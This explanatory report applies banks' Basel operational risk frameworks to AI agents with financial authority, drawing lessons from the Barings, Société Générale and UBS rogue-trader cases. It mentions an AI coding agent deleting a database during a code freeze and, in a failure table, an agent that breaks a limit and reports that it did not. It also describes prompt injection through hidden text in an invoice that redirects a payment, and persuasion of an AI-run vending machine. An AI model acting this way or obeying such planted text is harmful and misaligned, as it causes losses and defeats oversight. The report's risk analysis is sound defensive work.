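# Applying banks' operational risk frameworks to autonomous AI agents

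## What are operational risk and AI agents with financial authority?

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money through the ordinary running of its business, for example when a clerk pays the wrong account, a trader hides a position, a server fails or a thief gets in. Banks manage it under national regulations based on the Basel Framework, the rules set by the Basel Committee, which is the international body of bank supervisors. The Committee wrote those rules for banks in which employees and conventional software do the work. As of 2026, AI agents initiate some payments and trades instead. These agents are programs built on large language models that plan their own steps towards a goal and operate other software to carry them out. Banks have decades of practice in limiting the damage that a person with access to money can do, and the question is how much of that practice works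 on an agent.

### The Basel definition

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The standard sets how much capital banks hold against these losses.

Loss here means financial loss, so an error that somebody catches in time is a near miss. A process is inadequate if a bad payment gets through even when staff follow it correctly, and failed if somebody skips a step. "People" covers honest mistakes and theft, "systems" covers hardware, software and telecommunications, and external events include floods and fraud by outsiders. The Committee also counts legal risk, which includes fines, penalties and private settlements. It excludes strategic risk, such as entering a market that turns out to be unprofitable,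 and reputational risk, such as customers leaving because they no longer trust the bank.

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower does not repay, as when a bank lends to a builder who goes bankrupt. The Basel Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk* defines market risk as "the risk of losses arising from movements in market prices". A bank that holds government bonds, for example, loses money when interest rates rise and the bonds fall in value. Banks take credit and market risk on purpose because they earn money from lending and trading, but they earn nothing from an operational error such as sending a transfer twice. Market and operational risk can still be hard to separate. When a trader buys shares without permission and the shares fall, the loss comes from a price movement, yet the Committee lists unauthorised transactions under internal fraud, a category of operational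 risk. An AI agent that trades outside its mandate would raise the same question of classification.

### How the framework works

The Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types: internal fraud; external fraud; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices; damage to physical assets; business disruption and system failures; and execution, delivery and process management. Each type has narrower categories and examples, so a payment with a mistyped amount clearly counts as a data entry error. Supervisors may ask a bank to map its past losses onto the seven types, and the bank has to document the criteria it used.

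That assumes a record of past losses. The standard calls for ten years of loss data, or at least five for banks still moving to the current method. The Committee also says such data are most relevant when clearly linked to a bank's current activities and technology. This is a difficulty in applying the standard to agents, because a bank's last ten years of records describe work that employees and older software did.

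Controls are arrangements that prevent a loss or catch it early. In its *Operational risk* guidelines (2026), the Basel Committee asks boards to set clear lines of responsibility, keep duties separate and make sure the bank regularly tests its controls. Segregation of duties means that no one person or system may carry out all the steps of starting, approving, settling and recording a transaction. The most common form is maker-checker, in which one party enters a transaction and another approves it. Banks also limit transaction size and reconcile their books against outside records.

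Some losses still occur, and banks hold capital to absorb them. The capital requirement is the business indicator component multiplied by the internal loss multiplier (ILM). The component approximates the scale of the bank's business. To calculate it, the bank takes its business indicator, a figure drawn from its financial statements and mostly averaged over three years, and multiplies it by coefficients that rise from 12% to 18% with size. The ILM then raises or lowers the result according to the bank's own average losses over ten years. National supervisors may set the ILM at one for every bank, in which case past losses do not affect the requirement. The business indicator excludes staff and IT expenses, so replacing clerks with agents would not by itself change it.

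Banks divide responsibility for operational risk among three lines of defence. The first is the business unit that takes the risk, whose managers identify the risks in their own work, set up controls and report losses. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of those risks and challenges the unit's assessment. The third is internal audit or another independent reviewer, which examines the work of the other two. If a bank let an agent issue refunds, the customer service department would set the refund limit and report wrong refunds. The risk function would assess whether the limit was low enough and whether the department's tests of the agent were meaningful, and internal audit would later check that both had done this work. The Basel Committee wants each line to have adequate staff, tools and training, so a bank using an agent would need people in all three lines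 who understand how it can go wrong.

### Agents with financial authority

An agent with financial authority is an AI system that plans its own steps and can move money, trade, grant credit or commit its principal (the person or firm it acts for) to a contract without approval for each action. A strict definition helps because the industry's usage is loose. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) recommended some skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, partly because there was no clear definition.

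*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines a financial agent as a system that can create or discharge obligations, for instance by paying for data, routing an order or signing a transaction. Under this definition, a highly autonomous customer-service bot is not a financial agent if it can do neither, but a simple script that controls a wallet may be one. The script is a doubtful case, because a standing order also moves money without planning anything.

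Planning and authority together separate these agents from three older kinds of software. A chatbot produces text, and a person has to act on it before any money moves. A fixed trading algorithm moves money, often very fast, but its programmers specified in advance which conditions trigger which order, and it usually works within one firm, venue and strategy. A credit-scoring model turns facts about an applicant into a number, and a loan officer or a written rule determines what happens next. An agent might use such a model as one tool among several. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan-origination agent that pulls the credit file, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each entry in the bank's systems. The agent would have financial authority if the bank removed the pauses and let it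 issue the loan.

How much authority an agent has is a matter of degree, and 2026 supplies examples along most of the range.

**Propose.** At the Singaporean bank DBS, specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, according to Hsu and colleagues. Large American firms want to limit outside agents to similar or less authority. In October, the brokerage Charles Schwab began a pilot that lets traders connect an AI model to its systems but bars the model from moving money in client accounts (EconoTimes, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America announced the same bar within a week, though authorised connections may still read balances (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Caution is probably not the only motive, since US lenders were also telling regulators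 that agents could shift customers' idle deposits into higher-yielding products elsewhere (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

Strictly speaking, an agent that only proposes actions has no financial authority, but it can gain some without any change to its settings if reviewers accept its proposals reflexively. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by its approval log. If the log shows that reviewers take their time, edit proposals and sometimes reject them, people are really approving the actions. If it shows reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure.

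**Act within limits.** In late September the brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can tell the agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock, or to run a strategy overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time or require confirmation of each transaction, in which case the agent only proposes trades (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has offered a comparable service since June, in which assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay within limits that the user sets (The News International, 2026, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*).

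**Act freely.** The clearest examples come from outside banking. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent called Mona $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café in Stockholm. Mona hired staff, obtained permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In its first weeks it spent over $16,000, partly on setup, and made $5,700 in sales, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona's earlier orders had dropped out of its context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once, so it forgot what it had already bought. Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, runs a San Francisco shop, choosing the products and setting the prices, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders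 Too Many Candles* (2026).

Mona acted "freely" only within a budget, but Hsu and colleagues' scale of autonomy still has no place for such an agent. Even at their top tier, where nobody approves actions as they happen, software blocks any action outside a fixed boundary. They classify an agent without specified boundaries as "unprofiled", and say a bank that finds one should fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk.

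An AI agent can also lose money without incurring an operational loss. Losses from forgotten orders look like a system failure, but losses from a shop that few people want to visit look like the result of a poor business decision, which the Basel definition excludes. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent and run their own small businesses, and in early December 2026 all fifteen that the company listed had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, on twelve sales in total. A bank's risk department would probably attribute most of those losses to strategy.

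### The comparison with a trader, and its weak point

Bank controls are appealing for AI agents because agents and traders both pose what economists call the principal-agent problem. People delegate a task because doing it themselves would cost too much or require knowledge they lack, and for the same reasons they cannot check everything the delegate does. Gong points out that finance has long relied on such delegation to asset managers, brokers and custodians. Software makes the checking harder. Robinhood says that customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for agents by late September, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on its platform. That is an average of up to 200 transactions per account per day, more than most customers would want to review. Banks have lost money through poorly supervised delegates before, with the largest losses coming from rogue traders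 such as Nick Leeson at Barings, and they tightened their controls afterwards. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte therefore advise banks to treat agents as "accountable actors, similar to human employees", giving each agent an identity and logging everything it does.

The comparison works best when the agent acts for the bank itself. When a customer's agent errs, the bank may have no loss to record. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible. The bank may also be unable to tell an error from an instruction, because it can see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, a problem raised in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents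 are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, reports that sources at several banks say agents in customers' accounts have already acted independently of their users' instructions. Banks have a commercial interest in keeping agents out, so these claims deserve some caution.

The Basel definition of operational risk distinguishes "people" from "systems", and an agent has features of both. Agents fall within the definition either way, but it leaves open which precautions apply. Banks influence people through training, pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, and the Basel Committee wants employees to attest to a code of conduct. An agent would produce the attestation on request, but it would provide no assurance. Banks test systems before release and restrict their permissions. These precautions suit agents better, but an agent chooses its own route to a goal, so tests cover only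 some of what it may do. Its behaviour can also change when the vendor updates the underlying model, as Hsu and colleagues warn, even though its name and permissions stay the same.

Prompt injection is a clear example of this mixture. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts come from its principal. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice to an agent that pays suppliers and include a line in tiny white type saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. A clerk would not see the line, but the agent would read it and might send the payment to the fraudster's account. The fraudster would not need to break into the bank's systems, because the agent would make the payment with its own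 valid credentials and within its own limit.

Agents can also fall for open persuasion. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. Employees also fall for persuasion and forged invoices, but a bank can warn an employee who has been fooled, and that employee's colleagues may be harder to fool. If the bank runs a thousand copies of the same agent, an invoice that fools one may well fool the rest.

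## How did rogue traders evade controls, and what did banks change?

After three trading scandals, banks tightened many of the controls they might now apply to AI agents. Nick Leeson lost £927 million at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel €4.9 billion at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli $2.3 billion at UBS. Each used access his bank had given him, as an AI agent with valid credentials would, and each bank already had information that could have exposed him much earlier.

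### Barings, 1995

Leeson ran Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of a London merchant bank. He was authorised to arbitrage futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. Similar contracts on Japanese shares traded in Singapore and Osaka at slightly different prices, so he could buy on one exchange, sell on the other and keep the difference. Barings considered this low-risk because a fall in the market would cause a loss on one contract and a gain on the other. But for two and a half years Leeson also bet outright on Japanese share and bond prices and sold options that exposed the bank to unlimited losses, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry.

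The missing control was segregation of duties. A trading firm's front office makes trades, and its back office records them, pays for them and compares the firm's books with outside statements. As general manager in Singapore, Leeson controlled both offices. When the two answer to different people, a trader who wants to hide a loss has to deceive somebody or find an accomplice. The separation also catches honest mistakes, because a second person is unlikely to make the same one.

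Leeson hid the losses in an error account, which normally holds wrongly entered trades until they are corrected. According to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on the Singapore inspectors' report, he opened the account, number 88888, on 3 July 1992, almost as soon as the firm began clearing trades on the Singapore exchange, and its positions were large from the start. He booked unauthorised trades there and kept the account out of reports to London. An independent back office would have asked why an error account kept growing. The Independent reported that Leeson's staff had standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and give him the other.

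Losses on futures are hard to hide for long because the exchange demands cash, called margin, to back the positions. The Independent reported that Leeson reduced the demand by offsetting the error account's positions against a client's before the data reached the exchange. He still needed a lot of cash, which Barings sent without setting a limit. Just before the collapse, funding to Singapore was twice the group's capital. The head office was also well informed, as Singapore's inspectors found that details of the margin calls went to Baring Securities every day, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

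An internal audit had pointed to many of the weaknesses in August 1994, but management acted slowly or not at all. In early February 1995 an executive worried about an unreconciled position travelled to Singapore, and the head of the office there recognised at about the same time that Leeson should not be in charge of settlement. By then it was nearly too late to save Barings. The hidden loss had been just over £200 million at the end of 1994, against group capital of about £350 million, so the bank might have survived if it had discovered the loss then. The Japanese market fell from mid-January, and in the last two weeks of February all of Leeson's bets lost money at the same time. A quarter of the gross loss came on a single day. The total reached £827 million by 27 February, and closing the positions brought it to £927 million. The Dutch group ING later bought Barings for £1, as The Herald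 noted.

### Société Générale, 2008

Kerviel worked on an eight-person desk that traded turbo warrants, which give customers a leveraged bet on a share or index and lapse if the price crosses a set barrier. He quoted prices to customers and hedged what he sold. From July 2007 he also bought competitors' warrants that looked cheap and hedged those. Neither job required a large bet on the direction of the market, and the whole desk had a limit of €125 million on its net position. But in the first eighteen days of January 2008, Kerviel bought index futures worth €49 billion, according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's own inspectors.

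Kerviel hid his positions by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction. If he had sold €1 billion of futures, for instance, he could enter a fictitious purchase of the same size. The bank's risk system would add the two together and show almost no exposure. It would also show little profit or loss, because the fictitious trade lost whatever the real one gained. The inspectors found 947 of these trades. To hide profits he had realised, he recorded fictitious purchases and sales of the same shares at different prices. On 1 March 2007 he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale at €53, which removed €22.7 million of profit from his results. The inspectors found 115 such transactions.

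An invented trade is exposed as soon as somebody asks the other party to confirm it, so Kerviel invented trades that nobody would check for a while. Staff confirmed trades with distant start dates only a few days before those dates, and they reconciled trades with a subsidiary called ClickOptions once a month. If he entered the counterparty as "pending", the trade counted in the risk system but did not reach the back office. Before each check was due, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one.

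Weak supervision made this easier. The desk's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody did the job for two and a half months. In March Kerviel signed off the earnings of his own main portfolio, and by the end of that month he had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. The new manager, who had no trading background, checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit, but the fictitious trades had made that figure meaningless. The inspectors believe he would have caught the fraud if he had regularly looked at the database of the day's trades.

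#### The 74 alerts

Control staff noticed that something was wrong. The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten. Some alerts pointed to glaring problems, such as a trade that matured on a Saturday. In June 2007 accountants found mismatches of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's books and those of ClickOptions.

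Most of the alerts came to nothing because staff treated each one as a discrepancy to clear up. They asked Kerviel about it, he offered an explanation or cancelled the trade, and the discrepancy disappeared. When they wanted proof, he sometimes forged it, and the inspectors found seven fake emails. He also varied his methods so that he rarely had to deal with the same people. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, blamed the anomalies on recurring problems with recording trades.

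Staff at Société Générale had mostly followed the rules. The bank found only three instances in which they broke a control procedure that might have revealed the fraud. Procedures required them to resolve a mismatch, but not to verify the trader's explanation or to tell a superior when the amount was enormous, and few did either on their own initiative.

Kerviel's trading assistant may have colluded with him, which would have been a more serious breach of the separation between trading and operations. The assistant, who belonged to the operations division and was meant to be an early check on him, entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion, but they could not question the assistant and left the matter to the courts.

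All this comes from the bank's own investigation, and the bank had an obvious interest in showing that senior managers did not know. But the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which the board hired to review the inspectors' work, also blamed the institution. It found that resources for control had not kept up with the growth of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

#### How the fraud came to light

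In early January 2008, Kerviel changed the counterparty on eight fictitious trades from ClickOptions to an outside broker. On 7 January, the risk department's daily report showed a huge exposure to that broker, and staff suspected a data error. Two days later Kerviel cancelled the trades, which removed the exposure, and the risk department closed the case.

But the accountants were calculating the bank's regulatory capital using a copy of the data from before the cancellation. On 15 January their first results showed an unexpected €3 billion of risk-weighted assets. They kept asking questions even though another team had already accepted Kerviel's forged documents. One of them later called his own email asking for a further check "an excess of zealousness". Kerviel then named a different bank as his real counterparty. On Saturday 19 January a manager had somebody contact that bank, which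 revealed that the trade did not exist. Société Générale sold the €49 billion position over three days from 21 January and lost €6.4 billion. Kerviel had secretly made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion.

### UBS, 2011

Adoboli traded on UBS's London desk for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares. The desk could trade with the bank's own money, up to a net exposure of $50 million overnight or $100 million during the day. Three years after Société Générale's loss, he hid positions far above these limits in similar ways. The front-office system let him book a futures trade against a counterparty called "internal", without naming the part of UBS on the other side or creating a matching entry there. He also entered false ETF trades with late settlement dates and delayed recording real ones. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's regulator, gave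 these details in its *Final Notice* (2012), when it fined UBS £29.7 million.

UBS had built a system, the Supervisory Control Portal, to alert managers to cancelled, amended and late trades. After Adoboli's desk moved to a new division in April 2011, the portal kept sending the ETF report to his former supervisor. The futures report did not work until 26 August, and after that it went only to the traders.

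Staff elsewhere in the bank saw parts of the problem. Operations staff were used to mismatches from this desk and saw their job as helping traders clear them. In August, a junior product controller, whose team was responsible for validating the desk's profits, accepted Adoboli's requests to leave $1.6 billion of profit and loss out of the reported figures. A month-end check found an unexplained discrepancy of CHF 209 million, which was escalated to senior managers and then to a risk committee. The committee decided that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared the item on 31 August, and operations staff confirmed the next day that the positions were flat.

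UBS discovered the unauthorised trading on 14 September, and police arrested Adoboli the same day. A court later convicted him of two counts of fraud, acquitted him of four counts of false accounting and sentenced him to seven years in prison. An independent investigation found that he had been hiding smaller unauthorised trades since December 2008.

### What banks changed

**Separating front and back offices** was the main response to Barings' collapse. The official inquiry called segregation of duties "fundamental to any effective control system". The Reserve Bank of Australia thought Barings had neglected practices that many people already regarded as basic, so the rule was not new. But banks and supervisors became less willing to tolerate exceptions, and supervisors wrote the rule into their rulebooks, as in the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* (2012).

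Control staff looked at Kerviel's trades dozens of times and believed what he told them, so The Global Treasurer's *How Can Banks Stop the Rogue Trader?* (2008) was only half right to argue that he defeated this reform by keeping the second person from looking at the trade. The software also did not fully enforce the separation and let Kerviel make accounting adjustments that the bank reserved for trading assistants. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) lists tighter access to the bank's systems, partly through biometric identification, among its first corrective measures. Biometrics would probably not have stopped Kerviel, since the inspectors found no sign that he had used anyone else's login without that person's knowledge. Limiting what his own login could do would have been more useful.

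**Independent confirmation** means that staff ask the other party directly whether a trade exists, instead of relying on documents the trader supplies. Société Générale said it would confirm all transactions with all counterparties and watch for traders who cancelled or changed an unusual number of trades, according to Chrisafis and Gow (2008). These measures address the gap Kerviel used most, the time between entering a trade and having to prove it. They only work if they also cover internal trades. At UBS, a trade booked with "internal" had no identified counterparty for staff to ask.

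**Limits on gross positions.** A net limit applies to purchases minus sales, so a real sale of €30 billion and a fictitious purchase of €30 billion count as zero. A gross limit applies to their sum, €60 billion, so every fictitious trade increases the measured position. Barings had set no gross limit on Leeson's arbitrage. Société Générale drafted a trading handbook update in January 2008 that required daily checks of both net and gross positions, but had not circulated it when the fraud came to light. Legitimate arbitrage also involves large gross positions, so a limit high enough to permit it also leaves room to hide fictitious trades. That may be why some banks were slow to rely on gross limits. The desk limits that the FSA reports for UBS in 2011 were still net.

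**Compulsory leave.** Kerviel's fraud needed constant attention because he had to replace each fictitious trade before somebody checked it. A colleague covering for him would probably have found one. His managers raised his reluctance to take holidays four times, but accepted his explanation that his father had died. If every trader must take a block of leave, often two weeks, managers don't have to judge such explanations, though leave only helps if the person covering looks closely at the positions. When Société Générale later searched for similar frauds, it included low holiday use among the warning signs. It examined 315 employees and found no similar fraud.

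**Escalation of alerts.** Société Générale revised its procedures so that alerts would reach managers senior enough to act on them. This addressed the most damaging weakness in the case, that the person under suspicion could close the inquiry. But escalation has limits. At UBS, the CHF 209 million discrepancy reached senior people, who also relied on Adoboli to clear it.

### The Basel Committee's response

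Barings also changed what international supervisors asked of banks. Its collapse and the losses at the Japanese firm Sumitomo drew attention to the measurement of operational risk when the term had no agreed definition, according to GlobalCapital's *Operational Risk Measurement and Pricing*. Until then, the Basel Committee had mostly written about internal controls for particular activities, such as derivatives trading. In September 1998 it published the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), which covers all of a bank's activities. Its thirteen principles deal with management oversight, risk assessment, segregation of duties, the flow of information, monitoring and the correction of deficiencies, according to the press release *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems* (1998). Several closely match lessons of the Barings inquiry,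 such as the need for top management to quickly resolve any serious weakness that auditors find, which Barings had failed to do.

That same month the Committee published *Operational Risk Management*, based on interviews with about thirty major banks. It listed breakdowns in internal controls and corporate governance, such as dealers exceeding their authority, as the most important types of operational risk, ahead of fires and computer failures. The Committee said in *The Basle Committee releases paper on operational risk management* (1998) that most banks were only beginning to measure operational risk.

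The Basel Committee next proposed, in a June 1999 consultation, that banks hold capital against operational losses. This could have cost the hundred largest banks $126 billion. A working paper on how to regulate the risk followed in 2001, and guidance on sound practices in 2003. The work on capital eventually led to the formula that banks use now.

More capital could have kept Barings in business for longer, but it would not have revealed account 88888. The 1998 framework is still current. The Basel Committee's *Principle 26* (2024), which sets out what supervisors should expect of internal control and audit, lists it as a reference document.

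### Controls on paper and early profits

The UBS case shows that knowing about a control weakness can do little to prevent rogue trading. In March 2008, two months after Kerviel's fraud came to light, the FSA sent firms guidance on rogue trading that covered limits, front-office culture and the willingness of control staff to challenge traders. UBS considered the guidance in a review that July, which found that reports on cancelled trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. The review even suggested examining the ETF business, where Adoboli worked, separately.

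A follow-up in December 2010 concluded that the new portal had improved supervision and that training had dealt with the lack of challenge. It dropped the separate ETF review because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. By then Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years. The follow-up seems to have taken installing the portal and giving training as proof that the problems were solved, although neither showed that a supervisor would receive an alert and act on it.

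High profits made it easier for managers not to question traders. Barings managers acknowledged at one point that Leeson's supposedly low-risk arbitrage brought in over 60% of their worldwide derivatives revenue. The group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million, after it had set aside the same amount for bonuses, but left out £185 million of that year's losses in Singapore. At UBS, the ETF desk's revenue rose from $9 million in all of 2010 to $52 million by the second quarter of 2011. Some growth was expected after the desk moved and its limits increased, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits, and line managers made no enquiries. The desk broke its limits four times that summer, and after one breach its supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit while reminding them to ask permission next time.

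Kerviel, by contrast, made more than he could plausibly declare. He hid most of his 2007 gains and declared €43 million, six times his total for the year before and 59% of his desk's earnings. That included €25 million from trading with the bank's own money, although the inspectors calculated that his legitimate trading of this kind could have earned only about €3 million. The declared figure ranked him fifteenth among 143 traders in his division, high enough to support a request for a €600,000 bonus without looking impossible. The eight fictitious trades that exposed him were also hiding a profit. The accountants pursued them because they distorted a capital calculation, and until then none of his managers had examined in detail how he was making so much money.

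## Where do agent failures fit in the Basel event types?

In the Basel list, a hidden trading position is internal fraud and a mistyped payment is an execution error, even if the bank loses the same amount. The type affects how the bank responds, but not the capital formula, which uses total losses. Fraud usually leads to an investigation of people and closer surveillance, and an execution error leads to better checks on data. AI agents can cause both kinds of loss, but several of the definitions depend on who acted and what they intended, and with an agent neither is clear.

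### The seven event types

The Basel Committee sorts losses at three levels: the event type (level 1), a category within it (level 2) and examples of activities (level 3). The table summarizes each definition and lists the entries most likely to matter for agents.

| Event type | Basel definition in brief | Relevant entries (level 2: level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud, misappropriate property or circumvent the law, regulations or company policy, involving at least one internal party | Unauthorised activity: unreported transactions (intentional), unauthorised transaction types, mismarked positions (intentional). Theft and fraud: forgery, malicious destruction of assets, insider trading not on the firm's account |
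| External fraud | Acts by a third party intended to defraud, misappropriate property or circumvent the law | Theft and fraud: theft, forgery. Systems security: hacking damage, theft of information |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety laws, injury claims, and discrimination events | Diversity and discrimination: all discrimination types |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failure to meet a professional obligation to specific clients, or a flaw in a product's nature or design | Suitability, disclosure and fiduciary: suitability issues, breach of privacy. Improper practices: market manipulation, insider trading on the firm's account. Product flaws: model errors |
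| Damage to physical assets | Loss or damage from natural disasters or other events | None likely for an agent that handles only money and data |
| Business disruption and system failures | Disruption of business or failure of systems | Systems: hardware, software, telecommunications, utility outage |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transaction processing or process management, and relations with trade counterparties and vendors | Transaction capture, execution and maintenance: data entry, maintenance or loading error, model / system misoperation, other task misperformance. Vendors and suppliers: outsourcing, vendor disputes |

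These categories are much older than AI agents. The wording is almost identical in the Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* from 2003. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts detailed banking rules, proposed a revised list for European banks in its *Final Report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on Operational Risk Losses Mandates* (2025). In that report, the EBA notes that the Committee did not update the list when it replaced the capital formula.

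The revised version took effect on 23 September 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) keeps the seven event types, divides them into 26 categories of its own and allows no catch-all category. A bank must assign each loss to exactly one type and one category, choosing the most relevant if several fit.

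### Eight agent failures

The next table sorts eight plausible agent failures into event types, following the Basel text. The alternative is a type that another bank might reasonably choose, or that would apply if the facts were slightly different.

| Failure | Best fit | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads a bill and pays the wrong account | Execution: data entry error | External fraud, if somebody doctored the bill |
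| A trading agent miscalculates and exceeds its position limit | Execution: other task misperformance | Internal fraud, if an employee arranged it |
| A customer plants an instruction in a message and gets a refund | External fraud: theft | Execution, if nobody meant to deceive |
| An agent sells a risky fund to a customer who cannot afford losses | Clients, products and business practices: suitability | Execution, if the advice was sound but the agent bought the wrong fund |
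| The model vendor's service goes down and payments stop | Business disruption and system failures: software | Execution: outsourcing |
| An agent refuses a loan because of the applicant's sex | Clients, products and business practices | Employment practices: all discrimination types |
| An agent breaks a limit and reports that it did not | Execution | Internal fraud |
| An agent deletes a ledger while tidying a database | Execution: data maintenance error | Business disruption and system failures: software |

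**Payments and refunds.** Two identical transfers to the same wrong account can belong to different event types if their causes differ. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, covers two such causes. An agent may misread a bill and pay incorrectly, which is a processing failure because no attacker is involved. Or prompt injection in the bill may redirect the payment, which is external fraud because a third party intended to steal. A refund that a customer obtains through prompt injection is external fraud for the same reason. Theft is a more natural entry for it than "hacking damage", since the customer does not need to break into anything.

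When an agent breaks a trading limit through a miscalculation, the loss fits better under execution than under the Basel entry "exceeding client exposure limits", which concerns how much business a bank does with one client. The EU rules also give such losses a "market risk" label, which covers unauthorised positions above allocated limits. This partly addresses the overlap between market and operational risk.

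**Unsuitable advice** is the easiest case to classify. The Committee's definition covers unintentional and negligent failures towards clients, so the bank does not have to establish what the agent intended.

**Vendor outages** fit two Basel event types because the Committee lists outsourcing under execution and software under system failures. The EBA removed the overlap by making third-party risk a label that a bank can attach to any type of loss. A European bank would file the outage as a system failure and add the label.

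The Basel Committee put "all discrimination types" under employment practices, and its definition does not require the victim to be an employee. Read literally, the definition covers an agent that refuses a woman a mortgage because of her sex. The European Commission limited that category to employees, so in the EU the refusal goes under clients, products and business practices.

Discrimination by agents is a realistic concern. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated jobs that included lending, hiring and trading. In its discrimination tests, the share of actions that broke the rules ranged from zero for GLM-5 to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model.

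A refusal can also break the law if the bank gives the wrong reasons for it, because US lenders must tell rejected applicants the actual ones. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out that planted text that silently changes an agent's decision makes the bank's stated reasons false, even if nobody is harmed further. Outdated material can also distort decisions. Guda and colleagues deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, and an internal audit found that an old policy left among the agents' reference documents had led them to demand unnecessary verification. If that had cost the bank money, the loss would have fitted well under "reference data maintenance", another entry under execution.

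*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites the case of Replit, whose AI coding agent deleted a company's entire database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. If this happened to a bank's ledger, "execution error" would describe it better than "system failure", even though it would look like a system failure to everyone who needed the ledger. The database would have worked properly and carried out a valid command, and the mistake would have been in giving that command.

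### Three homes for one error

Suppose a bank's agent for paying suppliers mistakes a credit note, which reduces what the bank owes, for an invoice and pays €40,000 that the bank did not owe. Three level 3 entries might cover this. The language model misread the document, which could count as "model errors" under clients, products and business practices. The model is also software that failed, which could count as "software" under system failures. And the bank let the agent pay without a check that would have caught the credit note, which could count as "model / system misoperation" under execution.

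Researchers do not apply the event types consistently either. *How to spot outliers* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in investment banking, classifies both incorrect model implementation and "system-level deficiencies" as execution, although the Committee has a separate type for system failures.

The EU rules reduce the ambiguity somewhat. They classify losses from errors in a model's design, formulae or assumptions as "model methodology", under clients, products and business practices. If the bank installs a sound model incorrectly or uses it in the wrong context, the loss is "model implementation and use", under execution. The EBA separated the two categories because different parts of a bank generally handle design and implementation. This division suits a credit-scoring model built by the bank's own analysts. With an agent, however, the bank typically buys the language model from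 a vendor, writes the instructions and connects the model to the payment system. It may then be impossible to tell whether the model or the instructions caused a mistake.

Under model methodology, the European Commission notes that an error from an AI system that is a component of a model may count as model risk. With agents, however, the model is usually a component of the agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) identifies a deeper mismatch, that a conventional model produces an estimate while an agent produces an action. An estimate of a borrower's default risk can be slightly off and still be useful, but a €40,000 payment that the bank did not owe is a loss unless the supplier returns it.

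The definitions of the types narrow the choice. The Committee's clients type covers failures towards specific clients and flaws in products, and an agent that pays the bank's own suppliers involves neither. Respondents to the EBA's consultation asked where to record a model design error unrelated to clients or products. The EBA made no change, because it wanted each of its types to match a Basel type exactly. "System failure" suggests software that stopped or malfunctioned, but this agent ran normally and made a valid payment. Execution therefore seems the most sensible default whenever an agent completes a transaction wrongly.

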